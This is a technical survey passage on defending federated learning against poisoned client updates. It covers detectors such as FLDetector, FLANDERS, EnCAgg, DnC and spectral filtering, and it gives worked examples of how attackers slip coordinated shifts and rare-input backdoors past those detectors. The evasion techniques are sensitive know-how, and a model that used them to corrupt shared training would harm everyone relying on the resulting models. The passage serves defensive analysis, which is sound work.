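The Hessian $\hat H^t$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For the 199,210-parameter digit network, it would have about 40 billion entries, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent changes in the model and the updates. The server uses one approximation for all clients.

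In a one-parameter example, the parameter moves from 1 to 1.5 and the shared Hessian is 2. Each client's gradient is that client's curvature times the parameter's distance from the client's best value.

| Client | Gradient at 1 | Predicted at 1.5 | Actual at 1.5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, curvature 2, best value 3 | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Honest, curvature 2, best value 5 | −8 | −7 | −7 | 0 |
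| Honest, curvature 4, best value 3 | −8 | −7 | −6 | 1 |
| Reverses the first client's gradient | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| False labels, curvature 2, best value −3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first two clients are equally predictable despite having different data, which is the method's main advantage. The third is honest but gets a positive score because its curvature differs from the shared estimate. The client with false labels gets a perfect score because it trains consistently towards the wrong value. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows that consistency and honesty are different properties.

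In each round, the server divides every client's distance by the sum of all the distances, then averages each client's results over the last $N$ rounds to get its anomaly score. The server checks whether the scores form more than one group using the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random data would. If they do, k-means splits them into two groups and the server treats the higher-scoring group as malicious. Otherwise, it flags nobody. After a detection, the server removes the flagged clients and restarts training, which removes their earlier influence.

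Averaging over rounds smooths out chance variation but hides occasional attacks. Suppose four clients normally have equal distances, and one of them triples its distance when it attacks. If it attacks in every round, its score is 0.50 and the others' are 0.17. If it attacks in only one round in ten, its score is 0.275 and the others' are 0.242. FLDetector therefore needs clients that take part repeatedly and attackers that behave the same way for many rounds.

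### FLANDERS

Gabrielli and colleagues' filter, FLANDERS, forecasts all the clients' parameters together. The server puts the parameters from round $t$ into a matrix $\Theta_t$ with one column per client and assumes a *matrix autoregressive model*:

$$\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B+E_t .$$

Matrix $A$ describes how parameters depend on one another, $B$ describes how clients depend on one another, and $E_t$ is random noise. The server estimates $A$ and $B$ from recent rounds by least squares, alternately fixing one and solving for the other. A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the parameters it sent and the forecast. For example, if the forecast is (0.9, 1.8), a client that sends (0.92, 1.79) scores 0.0005 and one that sends (1.5, 1.0) scores 1. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores.

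Gabrielli and colleagues compared one honest client with one malicious client over 50 rounds on MNIST to support the assumption that honest clients are more predictable. Under all four attacks they tried, the honest client's consecutive models shared more information with each other than the malicious client's did. The differences were statistically significant, but comparing two clients gives little evidence of how much honest clients vary.

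The forecasting model is also very large for the data available. With 500 sampled parameters and 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ have 260,000 entries. The server fits them to at most two transitions between rounds, or 100,000 numbers, so the model can match past rounds exactly without learning anything that holds in the next one.

The detection results are nevertheless striking. All 100 clients took part in every round, and their data was non-IID (Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$). The table shows the MNIST results for the four untargeted attacks, with federated averaging applied after each filter.

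| Share of attackers | FLDetector's precision | FLANDERS's precision | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, FLDetector | Accuracy, FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19–22% | 100%, but 13% for one attack | 12–63% | 11–68% | 62–86% |
| 60% | 60–62% | 100% | 12–18% | 12–19% | 78–85% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 11–21% | 12–23% | 75–84% |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 86%. FLANDERS can work even when most clients are malicious because it compares each client with a forecast based on past rounds, whereas Krum and the median rely on most clients in the current round being honest.

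Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS needs no prior knowledge of the number of attackers, but in their experiments the server kept exactly as many clients as were honest. The experiments therefore show that FLANDERS can rank clients correctly, but not that it can choose a threshold. They also don't measure false alarms when nobody attacks, because the server would then keep every client. Differences of up to ten percentage points between the attack-free results with and without the filter probably reflect variation between runs.

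In the same setting, FLDetector's precision is about what random guessing would achieve. If 20% of clients are attackers, about 20% of randomly flagged clients will be attackers. However, the experiment drew a new random set of attackers in every round, while FLDetector averages each client's behaviour over many rounds. The result shows that FLDetector fails when attackers keep changing, but it is much weaker evidence of how FLDetector performs against a fixed group.

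The 13% in the table comes from an attack that optimises how far it can push the average. With 20% attackers, FLANDERS did worse than chance against this attack on MNIST and reached 58% precision on CIFAR-10. With 60% or 80% attackers, FLANDERS caught all of them. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that the attack becomes much more aggressive when attackers are in the majority, so the larger groups were easier to detect.

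*Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the paper by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, gives average scores for a test with ten clients. Under added noise on MNIST, honest clients scored 1.2 and attackers 211. Noise of that strength on 500 parameters alone has a length of about 224, so distance from the global model would have caught it without a forecast. Under the optimised attack, honest clients scored 0.54 and attackers 0.64. Reducing the sample from 500 parameters to 100 did not affect detection when 80% of clients were attackers, but these attacks change every parameter, so the result does not extend to attacks that change only a few.

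An update that matches the forecast gets an anomaly score of zero whether or not it is useful. In a test with 20 clients, attackers who knew which parameters the server had sampled replaced them with their own forecasts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25% with plain averaging and 10%, no better than guessing, when FLANDERS filtered the updates first. FLANDERS lowered accuracy because it selected the attackers' updates over honest ones. When the attackers had to guess which parameters mattered, FLANDERS made little difference with plain averaging and helped MultiKrum on two of three datasets.

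FLANDERS also needs clients to take part in consecutive rounds. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, on average only one of the ten also took part in the previous round. The server scores that client by its squared distance from the forecast and the others by their squared distance from the global model, then ranks them all together. Suppose honest training moves a model by a distance of 1 and the forecast is off by 0.2. An honest client that took part in the previous round then scores 0.04, while one that did not scores 1. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS is better suited to tens or hundreds of organisations than to millions of phones.

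One experiment tested partial participation on MNIST, with ten clients and two attackers. Accuracy was 92% when everyone took part, 83% when half did and 75% when a fifth did. But with a fifth taking part, the server received two updates and kept only one, so accuracy may have fallen more because of lost data than because of worse detection.

The first round is another weak point, because the server has no history to forecast from. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum for that round, but Krum needs an honest majority. If 80% of clients attack from the start, the history may be corrupt before FLANDERS makes its first forecast.

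### What refitting lets in

FLANDERS refits its model as training proceeds, so it must keep bad updates out of its history. If it stored a client's poisoned parameters, a similar poisoned update in the next round would look predictable, while a return to honest training would look suspicious. Before refitting, the server therefore replaces each flagged client's column in the history with that client's earlier parameters or the global model. Updates that aren't flagged stay in the history, so an attacker who stays just below the threshold can still shift the reference a little in every round.

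A running mean shows how far this can go. Suppose the server's reference $m$ keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% of each round's average accepted update. Measure everything along one direction, in standard deviations of the honest updates, which stay centred at zero. Attackers supply 20% of the accepted updates and place each one two standard deviations above the current reference. The round's average is then $0.2(m+2)+0.8\times0$, so the next reference is

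$$m'=0.9m+0.1\times0.2\,(m+2)=0.92m+0.04 .$$

The reference stops moving at $m=0.5$, where the honest updates pull it back as hard as the attackers push. It gets halfway there in about eight rounds. At $m=0.5$, attackers can send updates 2.5 standard deviations from the true centre, compared with 2 at the start.

If the reference took only 1% of each round's average, the limit would be the same, but the reference would need about 86 rounds to get halfway there. A slower reference also lags further behind honest changes. If the honest centre moves by 0.1 standard deviations per round, a reference that takes 10% trails it by one standard deviation, and one that takes 1% eventually trails it by ten. Many honest clients would then fail the check even without an attack.

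Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this problem for detectors that score network traffic by its distance from a continually updated mean. If the detector accepts anything within a radius $r$ and attackers supply a fraction $\nu$ of the data, their bound on the average shift is

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r .$$

With $\nu=0.2$ and $r=2$, this gives the same 0.5. With $\nu=0.5$ the limit is 2, and with $\nu=0.8$ it is 8. An attacker who supplies all the data can move the mean any distance, at a speed that depends on how the detector weights old and new points. If each new point has a weight of 1/100, moving the mean by $3r$ takes 300 attack points. If all points since the start have equal weight and the first 100 are honest, the same shift takes about 1,900 attack points. Equal weighting slows the attacker, but it also makes the detector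 adapt more and more slowly to honest change.

The bound of 0.5 assumes that the server accepts every honest update. If the server rejects everything more than two standard deviations from the current reference, it also rejects some honest updates that would pull the reference back. If honest updates are normally distributed and attackers still supply 20% of the accepted updates, the reference settles at about 0.67. If attackers supply half, it never settles. Their updates all lie at $m+2$, while every accepted honest update lies at $m-2$ or above, so the average always exceeds $m$.

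Re-estimating the spread is even riskier. Suppose attackers supply 20% of the accepted updates and place half of them two estimated standard deviations above the mean and half two below. Ignoring the few honest updates that the server rejects, the estimate $\sigma$ settles where

$$\sigma^2=0.2\,(2\sigma)^2+0.8 ,$$

which gives $\sigma=2$, twice the true value. Attackers can then send updates four true standard deviations from the centre. If they supply 25% of the accepted updates, $\sigma$ grows without limit. A server can prevent this by capping the spread or by estimating it only from clients it trusts.

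### Attackers who change their behaviour

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) considers attackers who decide separately in each round whether to poison their updates. The number of active attackers can then range from none to all of them, so a rule that always excludes a fixed share of clients, or the smaller of two clusters, removes honest clients in rounds with little or no poisoning.

A fixed clustering radius either rejects honest updates or admits malicious ones as gradients change, so EnCAgg, by Zhang and colleagues, sets the radius each round using a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It uses PCA to reduce the updates to two dimensions and measures the distances between the known honest clients. It then takes one of the shorter distances as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins nearby points into clusters. If honest updates shrink by half, these distances do too,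 so the radius adjusts without the server having to trust the other clients.

The server keeps the cluster closest to the known honest clients, along with isolated points that might be honest. A small neural network then generates artificial points near the edge of the cluster, and the server clusters everything again. These artificial points can connect isolated honest updates to the cluster, and the server discards them before averaging. Attackers could make similar connections by sending a chain of updates that leads away from the cluster, so the server also limits how far any member can be from a known honest client.

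The method needs at least two known honest clients that are representative of the others. Two hospitals with nearly identical patients would give a very small radius, and the server might then exclude every hospital with different patients. The method can also miss a malicious change because it checks only two PCA dimensions. The paper's bound on the full squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one includes the term $2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$, where $n$ is the number of clients, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the second component. For 100 clients and the 199,210-parameter digit network, this term is about 39 million times $\lambda_2$, which makes the bound far too loose to be reassuring.

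Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed the defences they compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news-recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of attackers. But EnCAgg relies on known honest clients, so the comparison favours it over any method that has none.

### Watching each client's loss

A server can also track a single number per client. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* proposes FL-LTD, in which each client reports its training loss $\ell^t$ and the server calculates the relative change

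$$\Delta^t=\frac{|\ell^t-\ell^{t-1}|}{\ell^{t-1}} .$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The server flags a client if $\Delta^t$ is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high, which might mean the client has stopped training. Using a relative change avoids the scale problem, since falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and from 0.050 to 0.045 both give 0.1.

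When losses are very small, a harmless increase from 0.002 to 0.004 gives $\Delta^t=1$, the same as an increase from 0.5 to 1. FL-LTD ignores stagnation when the loss is low, but its published rule has no such exception for spikes, so it could flag honest clients late in training.

A flag reduces a client's weight for a fixed number of rounds, and any new flag restarts the count. With five clients and a reduced weight of 0.1, a flagged client has about 2.4% of the influence instead of 20%. The fixed period stops an attacker from regaining full influence by behaving well for one round. A hospital with a new scanner can still regain full weight once its loss settles. But if the model learns too little from that hospital while its weight is low, its loss may stay high and stop changing, and the server will flag it again for stagnation.

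The evidence for FL-LTD is very limited. The experiment used MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds. Accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with ordinary averaging, the only method it was compared against. The attacker supposedly changed only its reported loss, which ordinary averaging does not use. The paper does not explain how a false loss could then reduce accuracy to 41%, so the attacker may also have sent harmful updates that the paper does not describe.

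The server can avoid relying on these reports by measuring the loss itself, as Kritharakis and colleagues do when they rank updates by their loss on a trusted dataset. A client cannot fake that loss directly, and the server could track it over time in the same way. But the trusted dataset can become outdated too. If hospitals switch to a new scanner and the server's test images all come from the old one, the updates that help most with the new images may look worse in every round.

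## How much harm can hide inside normal variation in high dimensions

In a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters, an attacker can do serious damage while keeping every update just inside the accepted range. Tiny changes to every parameter can add up to a large change in the model, even if each is smaller than the ordinary differences between honest clients.

### Why a shifted update can look more normal than an honest one

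Suppose updates have $d=200{,}000$ coordinates, and honest clients' values vary independently around a common mean with standard deviation $\sigma=0.001$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2=0.4$, so they lie about 0.63 apart. This distance varies little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of only about 0.001, because the random differences across 200,000 independent coordinates largely average out.

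An update equal to the honest mean plus $c$ standard deviations in every coordinate has a squared distance of about $d\sigma^2(1+c^2)$ from an honest update. For any $c$ below 1, this is less than the squared distance between two honest updates. The table uses $c=0.5$.

| Update | Distance from the honest mean | Distance from each honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Honest mean plus half a standard deviation everywhere | 0.22 | 0.50 |

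A test based on distance therefore ranks the shifted update as more normal than any honest one. If one of 100 clients sends the shifted update and the server allows for one bad client, that update gets a Krum score of about 24 and the honest ones get about 39, so Krum selects the shifted one. The shifted update's total displacement, $c\sigma\sqrt d$, is 0.22 here. With 100 times as many parameters it would be 2.2, even though each coordinate would move by the same amount as before.

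In this idealised example, the server could catch the update because its distance from the others, 0.50, is far below the usual 0.63. Real clients are less uniform. If some clients' noise is 30% smaller than usual and others' is 30% larger, honest clients' distances range from 0.44 to 0.82, and 0.50 falls within the normal range.

A test along the direction of the shift would catch it easily. Honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 along any one direction, so a shift of 0.22 is 224 standard deviations. But along a direction chosen at random, the shift typically amounts to only half a standard deviation. Random projection doesn't help much either, because it preserves the distances that make the shifted update look normal.

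With 100 updates in 200,000 dimensions, a server that chooses the direction after looking at the updates can find one that makes any client look extreme. Each honest update lies 0.45 from the mean, which is 447 standard deviations along the direction of its own noise.

### How the shift adds up

When 20 of 100 clients send the shifted update, its effect depends on how the server combines the updates. The table shows how far the result moves on average.

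| Rule | Shift per coordinate (standard deviations) | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Trimmed mean, removing 20% at each end | 0.17 | 0.075 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Krum, which selects a shifted update | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Plain averaging does best because the 80 honest updates dilute the shift. The trimmed mean discards honest values at both ends but keeps the attackers' shifted values, which lie near the middle, so the attackers' share of the remaining values rises from a fifth to a third.

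None of these movements is unusually large for a single round. Even when all 100 clients are honest, their average is typically 0.045 from the true mean by chance. An honest update chosen by Krum would be 0.45 from the mean, twice as far as the shifted one. Under plain averaging, chance errors point in a different direction each round and partly cancel, so they add up to about 0.45 after 100 rounds, but a shift that always points the same way adds up to 4.5 unless honest training corrects it.

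### Finding the shared direction

Attackers' shifts add up only if they share a direction, and the server can look for that direction. If 20 attackers chose independent directions, together they would shift the average by about 0.010, instead of 0.045 with a shared direction.

*Spectral filtering* finds the direction along which the updates vary most, then removes the updates with the largest projections on it. It can repeat this until the largest remaining variance is no greater than honest clients could plausibly produce. Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced such methods in 2016 for robust mean estimation, which means estimating an average when some of the data are corrupt. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) applies a later version to updates from clients that take several training steps per round.

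If a share $\alpha$ of clients has a common shift of length $\ell$, the shift adds $\alpha(1-\alpha)\ell^2$ to the variance along its direction. For the 20 clients above, this is $0.2\times0.8\times0.05=0.008$, or 8,000 times the variance $\sigma^2$ of one coordinate. With $m$ clients and no attack, the largest variance in any direction is about

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/m}\right)^2\approx2{,}100\,\sigma^2 .$$

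The variance the server measures exceeds $\sigma^2$ because the server chooses the direction that best fits the noise in its 100 updates. The attackers' direction still stands out clearly. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) similarly finds that the variance from a shared shift grows with the dimension and is much larger than the sampling error.

Smaller attacks are harder to find. If the 20 clients shift by a tenth of a standard deviation instead of half, they add 320 units of variance, less than the 500 or so that a single client adds with the original shift.

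Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, used this idea in a federated defence called divide-and-conquer (DnC). It samples coordinates at random, finds the direction in which the client updates vary most, and removes the clients whose updates have the largest squared projections onto it. The number it removes depends on how many attackers the server expects. DnC can repeat this with several random samples and average only the updates from clients that pass every time.

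They sample coordinates partly because they consider a full spectral analysis computationally impossible, with a running time that grows as $d^3$. That is true if the server builds the full covariance matrix, but the server can obtain the same direction from the 100 × 100 matrix of inner products between updates, which takes about two billion multiplications for this example. Sampling 10,000 coordinates, as they did in their IID experiments, does little harm when the shift is spread evenly. The attackers then add 400 units of variance, compared with about 120 in the direction where pure noise varies most. DnC can miss a change confined to a few coordinates because it may not sample them.

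DnC's guarantee requires the squared distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one to be at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of attackers and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance in every direction. With 20% attackers, this minimum is 30 units, far below the 50,000 of the shift in the example. However, the guarantee uses the true direction of greatest variance, which a server has to estimate. With 100 updates, noise alone can produce a variance of 2,100 units, so a shift just above the theoretical minimum would be practically undetectable.

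### Honest clients with strong directions of their own

Spectral filtering works in the example because honest updates vary equally in all directions. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 clients are hospitals with a different scanner, and that their average update differs from the other hospitals' by 0.45. This difference adds $0.3\times0.7\times200{,}000=42{,}000$ units of variance, more than five times what the attackers add.

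The direction of greatest variance now separates the scanners. Because the 30 hospitals with the different scanner are a minority, they lie farther from the overall average along this direction than the other 70 clients. If all 20 attackers are among those 70, a filter that removes 20 clients removes 20 honest hospitals and no attackers. A second pass would probably make the same mistake, because the ten hospitals that remain from the minority add about 22,000 units and the 20 attackers add about 9,400.

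Averaging each client's updates over several rounds does not solve this, because the difference between scanners persists along with the attackers' shift. Over 25 rounds, the independent noise shrinks from 0.45 to 0.09. Honest clients with the same scanner then lie about 0.13 apart, while a client that repeats the shift lies 0.24 from each of them. A simple distance test would catch that client if all hospitals used the same scanner, but the difference between scanners is 0.45, twice the attackers' shift. If the server knows which scanner each hospital uses, it could filter each group separately.

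*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 17 defences against 15 attacks, shows that varied client data can greatly weaken DnC. On MNIST, when clients sent an update after every training step, DnC's average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell from 95.1% with IID data to 66.1% with non-IID data. Without attacks, average accuracy across the defences fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the harder learning task explains little of DnC's decline. But on CIFAR-10, when clients trained for several steps before sending an update, DnC's accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.4%.

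### What theory guarantees

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, identified a related weakness. Ordinary noise makes honest updates differ by a distance that grows with $\sqrt d$, so a malicious update can change a single coordinate by an amount of that order and still look close to them. In the example, shifting one coordinate by 0.22, or 224 standard deviations, moves an update as far as shifting all 200,000 by half a standard deviation. A rule that uses only distance can't distinguish the two changes, but a coordinate-wise rule would remove the first.

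Bulyan, a proposed remedy, first selects updates by distance, as Krum does, then takes a trimmed mean of each coordinate. This greatly limits how far attackers can move a single coordinate, but the guarantee requires at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ bad ones. Small changes spread over all coordinates can still get through.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares how the error of different methods grows with the dimension. The table gives the order of the final model's error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each of $m$ clients holds $s$ examples, and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious.

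| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | $\sqrt{\alpha d/s+d^2/(ms)}$ |
| Spectral filtering, basic version | $\sqrt{\alpha/s+d^2/(ms)}$ |
| Spectral filtering, adjusted settings | $\sqrt{\alpha/s+d/(ms)}$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $\sqrt{\alpha/s+d/(ms)}$ |

Filtering removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the attackers' part of the error, which is 447 in the example. The basic version can tolerate almost half of the clients being malicious. Zhu and colleagues have not established how many malicious clients the adjusted version tolerates.

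The guaranteed error still depends on the dimension through the ordinary sampling term, even though the attackers' term no longer does. With 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, the attackers' term under the square root is $0.2/s$ and the sampling term is $2{,}000/s$, so the guaranteed error is about 100 times what the attackers' term alone would give. The two terms would be equal only with a million clients, so the better rate gives a server with 100 clients little protection.

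The guarantees also assume that clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which gives it a single minimum. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss. The guarantees further assume a limit on how much honest gradients vary in any direction, and varied data can make that limit very loose. In the scanner example, the standard deviation of honest updates is about 200 times larger along the scanner direction than along the others, and the limit has to allow for that larger value.

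*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* said in 2019 that the assumptions behind such guarantees often do not hold. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) cites more recent lower bounds as evidence that very large models trained on varied data are hard to secure in practice.

Shortcuts that reduce computation can make the error depend on the dimension again. Zhu and colleagues report that standard filtering requires computation proportional to $\alpha m^2d^3$, though they note that faster algorithms achieve the same error rate with computation roughly proportional to $md$. A simpler shortcut is to divide the vector into blocks and filter each one separately. If the filter allows an error of $e$ in each of 200 blocks, the total error can reach $\sqrt{200}\,e$, or about $14e$. For blocks of a fixed size, this limit grows with $\sqrt d$.

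### Measured failures since 2019

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that small coordinated shifts in parameters can substantially reduce accuracy. Shifting every participant's parameters by half a standard deviation reduced the best accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST.

They then let 20% of participants shift their parameters by one standard deviation on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, since accuracy started at 59.6%, which puts Krum's final accuracy at about 20%. The ranking matches the calculation above, in which Krum adopts the whole shift and averaging dilutes it.

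All participants had IID data, so the attack did not depend on unusual clients to hide among. The claim that it evaded all existing defences applied only to the aggregation rules of the time, and a variational autoencoder later detected most of the clients using it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found even larger losses in 2021 by designing attacks for each aggregation rule. With Krum, making 5% of clients malicious was enough to reduce a CIFAR-10 model to random guessing. Detailed knowledge of the system often made little difference to the attackers' success. For one CIFAR-10 model protected by MultiKrum, accuracy fell by 36.8 points when the attackers knew the rule and every honest update, and by 31.7 points when they knew neither. On FEMNIST, where clients' data vary more, the corresponding losses were 78.8 and 55.3 points.

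The attacks did less damage when only 10 of 50 clients took part in each round, because many rounds included few or no attackers.

DnC did much better on IID data. With 20% malicious clients, the strongest attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.6% to 61.5%, while the best earlier rule left it at 30.8%. On all the IID datasets, the strongest attack against DnC was the one designed to evade it, so testing DnC only against older attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

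Zhang, Liu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark also shows that the effect of these attacks depends strongly on the setting. Averaged over the defences, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced MNIST accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%, but CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the small drop on CIFAR-10 to the small changes the attack's standard version makes. Random noise and reversed updates did more damage on CIFAR-10, so a server still needs protection against crude attacks.

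Attackers could hide more easily when data varied more between clients. The benchmark included one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks, which keeps malicious updates no farther from honest updates than honest updates are from one another. On MNIST, with an update after every training step, average accuracy under this attack was 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data.

Two papers claim successful attacks under tighter restrictions on the attacker. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports that malicious clients defeated eight defences on six datasets without communicating with one another. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that clients can largely evade eleven defences by altering only their training data. Each paper tests its own attack, so the results need independent confirmation. Mouri and colleagues concede that a trusted dataset at the server can help,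 but object that keeping client data there violates a basic principle of federated learning.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) note in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the impact of poisoning on production systems is not fully understood. Many experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would mean 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million phones, but two compromised hospitals in a group of ten.

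### Backdoors on rare inputs

A small change to the model can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose one output is a weighted sum of features, and a rare input activates 10,000 of them, each with a value of 1. Increasing each of those weights by 0.0001 raises the output for that input by 1. The change has a Euclidean length of only 0.01, and adding it to an honest update from the earlier example would lengthen that update by about 0.03%. The output for an ordinary input that activates only 100 of those features changes by 0.01, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

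If the server knew the rare input, it could easily detect the change. Honest noise in the same 10,000 weights typically changes the output by about 0.1, so a change of 1 is ten standard deviations. As with the shared shift, it is hard to find the direction to test. If such inputs make up one in 10,000 examples, a test set of 1,000 examples drawn at random has about a 90% chance of containing none.

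Honest training may also leave the backdoor in place. A client with 100 examples has only about a 1% chance of holding an input that triggers it, so most clients have no data that would correct the model's response. Even a small change can therefore build up over many rounds.

Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors that applied to a single training image. On MNIST, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, while overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with every aggregation rule they tried. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by up to 5.4 points. An operator training a new model might not notice that drop without knowing what accuracy to expect.

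Backdoors triggered by a simple pixel pattern can succeed more often than those based on rare inputs. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, pixel-pattern backdoors worked 73.3% of the time on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, compared with 59.7% and 40.5% for backdoors based on unusual examples. The pixel-pattern backdoors also kept ordinary accuracy within 1.5 points of its value without an attack.

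### Limiting the damage that detection misses

A server can limit the effect of updates it fails to recognise as malicious. *Norm clipping* shortens every update longer than a limit $M$ to length $M$ and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\Delta_k'=\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)} .$$

If 20% of equally weighted clients are malicious and $M=0.5$, together they can contribute at most 0.1 to the average in each round.

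The bound is loose in high dimensions. To leave honest updates intact, $M$ must be at least about 0.45 in the example, and nearly all of an honest update's length is noise that averaging cancels. Attackers can send updates of the same length that all point in one direction, which moves the average by 0.09 per round, twice as far as the half-standard-deviation shift did. But this would add 32,000 units of variance along that direction, making the attack much easier for a spectral filter to detect. Clipping and filtering therefore work better together than alone.

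Clipping limits how far attackers can move the model in each round, but the total displacement also depends on how much of it honest training undoes. Suppose attackers move the model by 0.045 each round. If honest clients undo 10% of the accumulated displacement each round, it settles at 0.45. If they undo only 0.1%, because the change matters only for rare inputs, the displacement can eventually reach 45. Norm clipping should therefore protect overall accuracy better than it protects against backdoors.

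The benchmark results fit this explanation. Under untargeted attacks, norm clipping raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 77.9% on MNIST and from 57.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with plain averaging. Against targeted attacks on MNIST, most of them backdoors, clipping barely changed the attack success rate, which was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% without it.

Other defences reduced the success rate of these targeted attacks much further, to 27.8% with Bulyan, 22.2% with FLAME (which combines clipping with clustering and added noise) and 18.8% with FLTrust (which compares updates with a trusted reference). FLTrust was also the only defence to average at least about 80% accuracy under untargeted attacks on non-IID data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the server's reference data coming from the same distribution as the clients' data.

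As in earlier tests, robust rules lost accuracy when data differed between clients. On non-IID MNIST, with an update after every training step, accuracy under targeted attacks averaged 94.7% with plain averaging, 77.7% with Bulyan and 75.7% with Krum. Accuracy with norm clipping was 95.0%, but the attacks still succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for Bulyan.

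## Screening when individual updates are encrypted or noised

The detectors described so far need to read each client's update, but an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard. Models that predict the next word commonly have at least one parameter per word whose gradient is nonzero only if the person typed that word. A server could therefore list the words someone recently typed by looking for nonzero entries in the update. Clients can prevent this by encrypting or adding noise to their updates, but both make screening harder.

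### How secure aggregation hides an update

In secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C change one parameter by 2, 1 and 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 99. A and B share a mask of 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 18.

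| Client | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40 + 75 | 17 |
| B | 1 | −40 + 18 | 79 |
| C | 3 | −75 − 18 | 10 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 106, or 6 modulo 100 |

The masks are uniformly random, so each number sent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the true change is. In practice, each pair of clients generates a mask for every parameter from a short shared key.

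If C goes offline before sending its number, the other two masked numbers add up to 96 instead of 3, because C's masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore hold pieces of one another's keys, and enough clients together can reconstruct C's masks. A dishonest server could unmask C's update by pretending that C had gone offline, so each client also adds a second, private mask. The other clients will help remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

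Suppose a fault changes C's value from 3 to −30. With its mask of 7, C now sends 77 instead of 10, and the server cannot tell that either number is unusual. The sum becomes 73, which represents −27 modulo 100, so the server can see that something is wrong but not which client caused it. Autoencoders, density models, clustering and FLDetector all need the individual values that the masks hide. The server can still test the combined model, and it can compute some robust rules from repeated sums, as Pillutla and colleagues do for the geometric median.

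### Proving that a hidden update passes a check

A client can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove to the server that its hidden update meets some condition without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to limit the size of updates. Each client sends a *commitment* to every parameter, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. The server can combine the commitments to get the sum without opening any of them. The client also proves that each parameter, or the length of the whole update, is within a limit. Clients don't have to trust the server with their updates, but the sum is guaranteed to be correct only if the server follows the protocol.

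These proofs enforce the same limit as norm clipping, so a reversed update still passes. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report, which reveals those lengths to the server. The limit stopped an attacker from planting a backdoor in a single round by scaling up one update. But an attacker who took part in every round could still plant a backdoor on rare inputs. Its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

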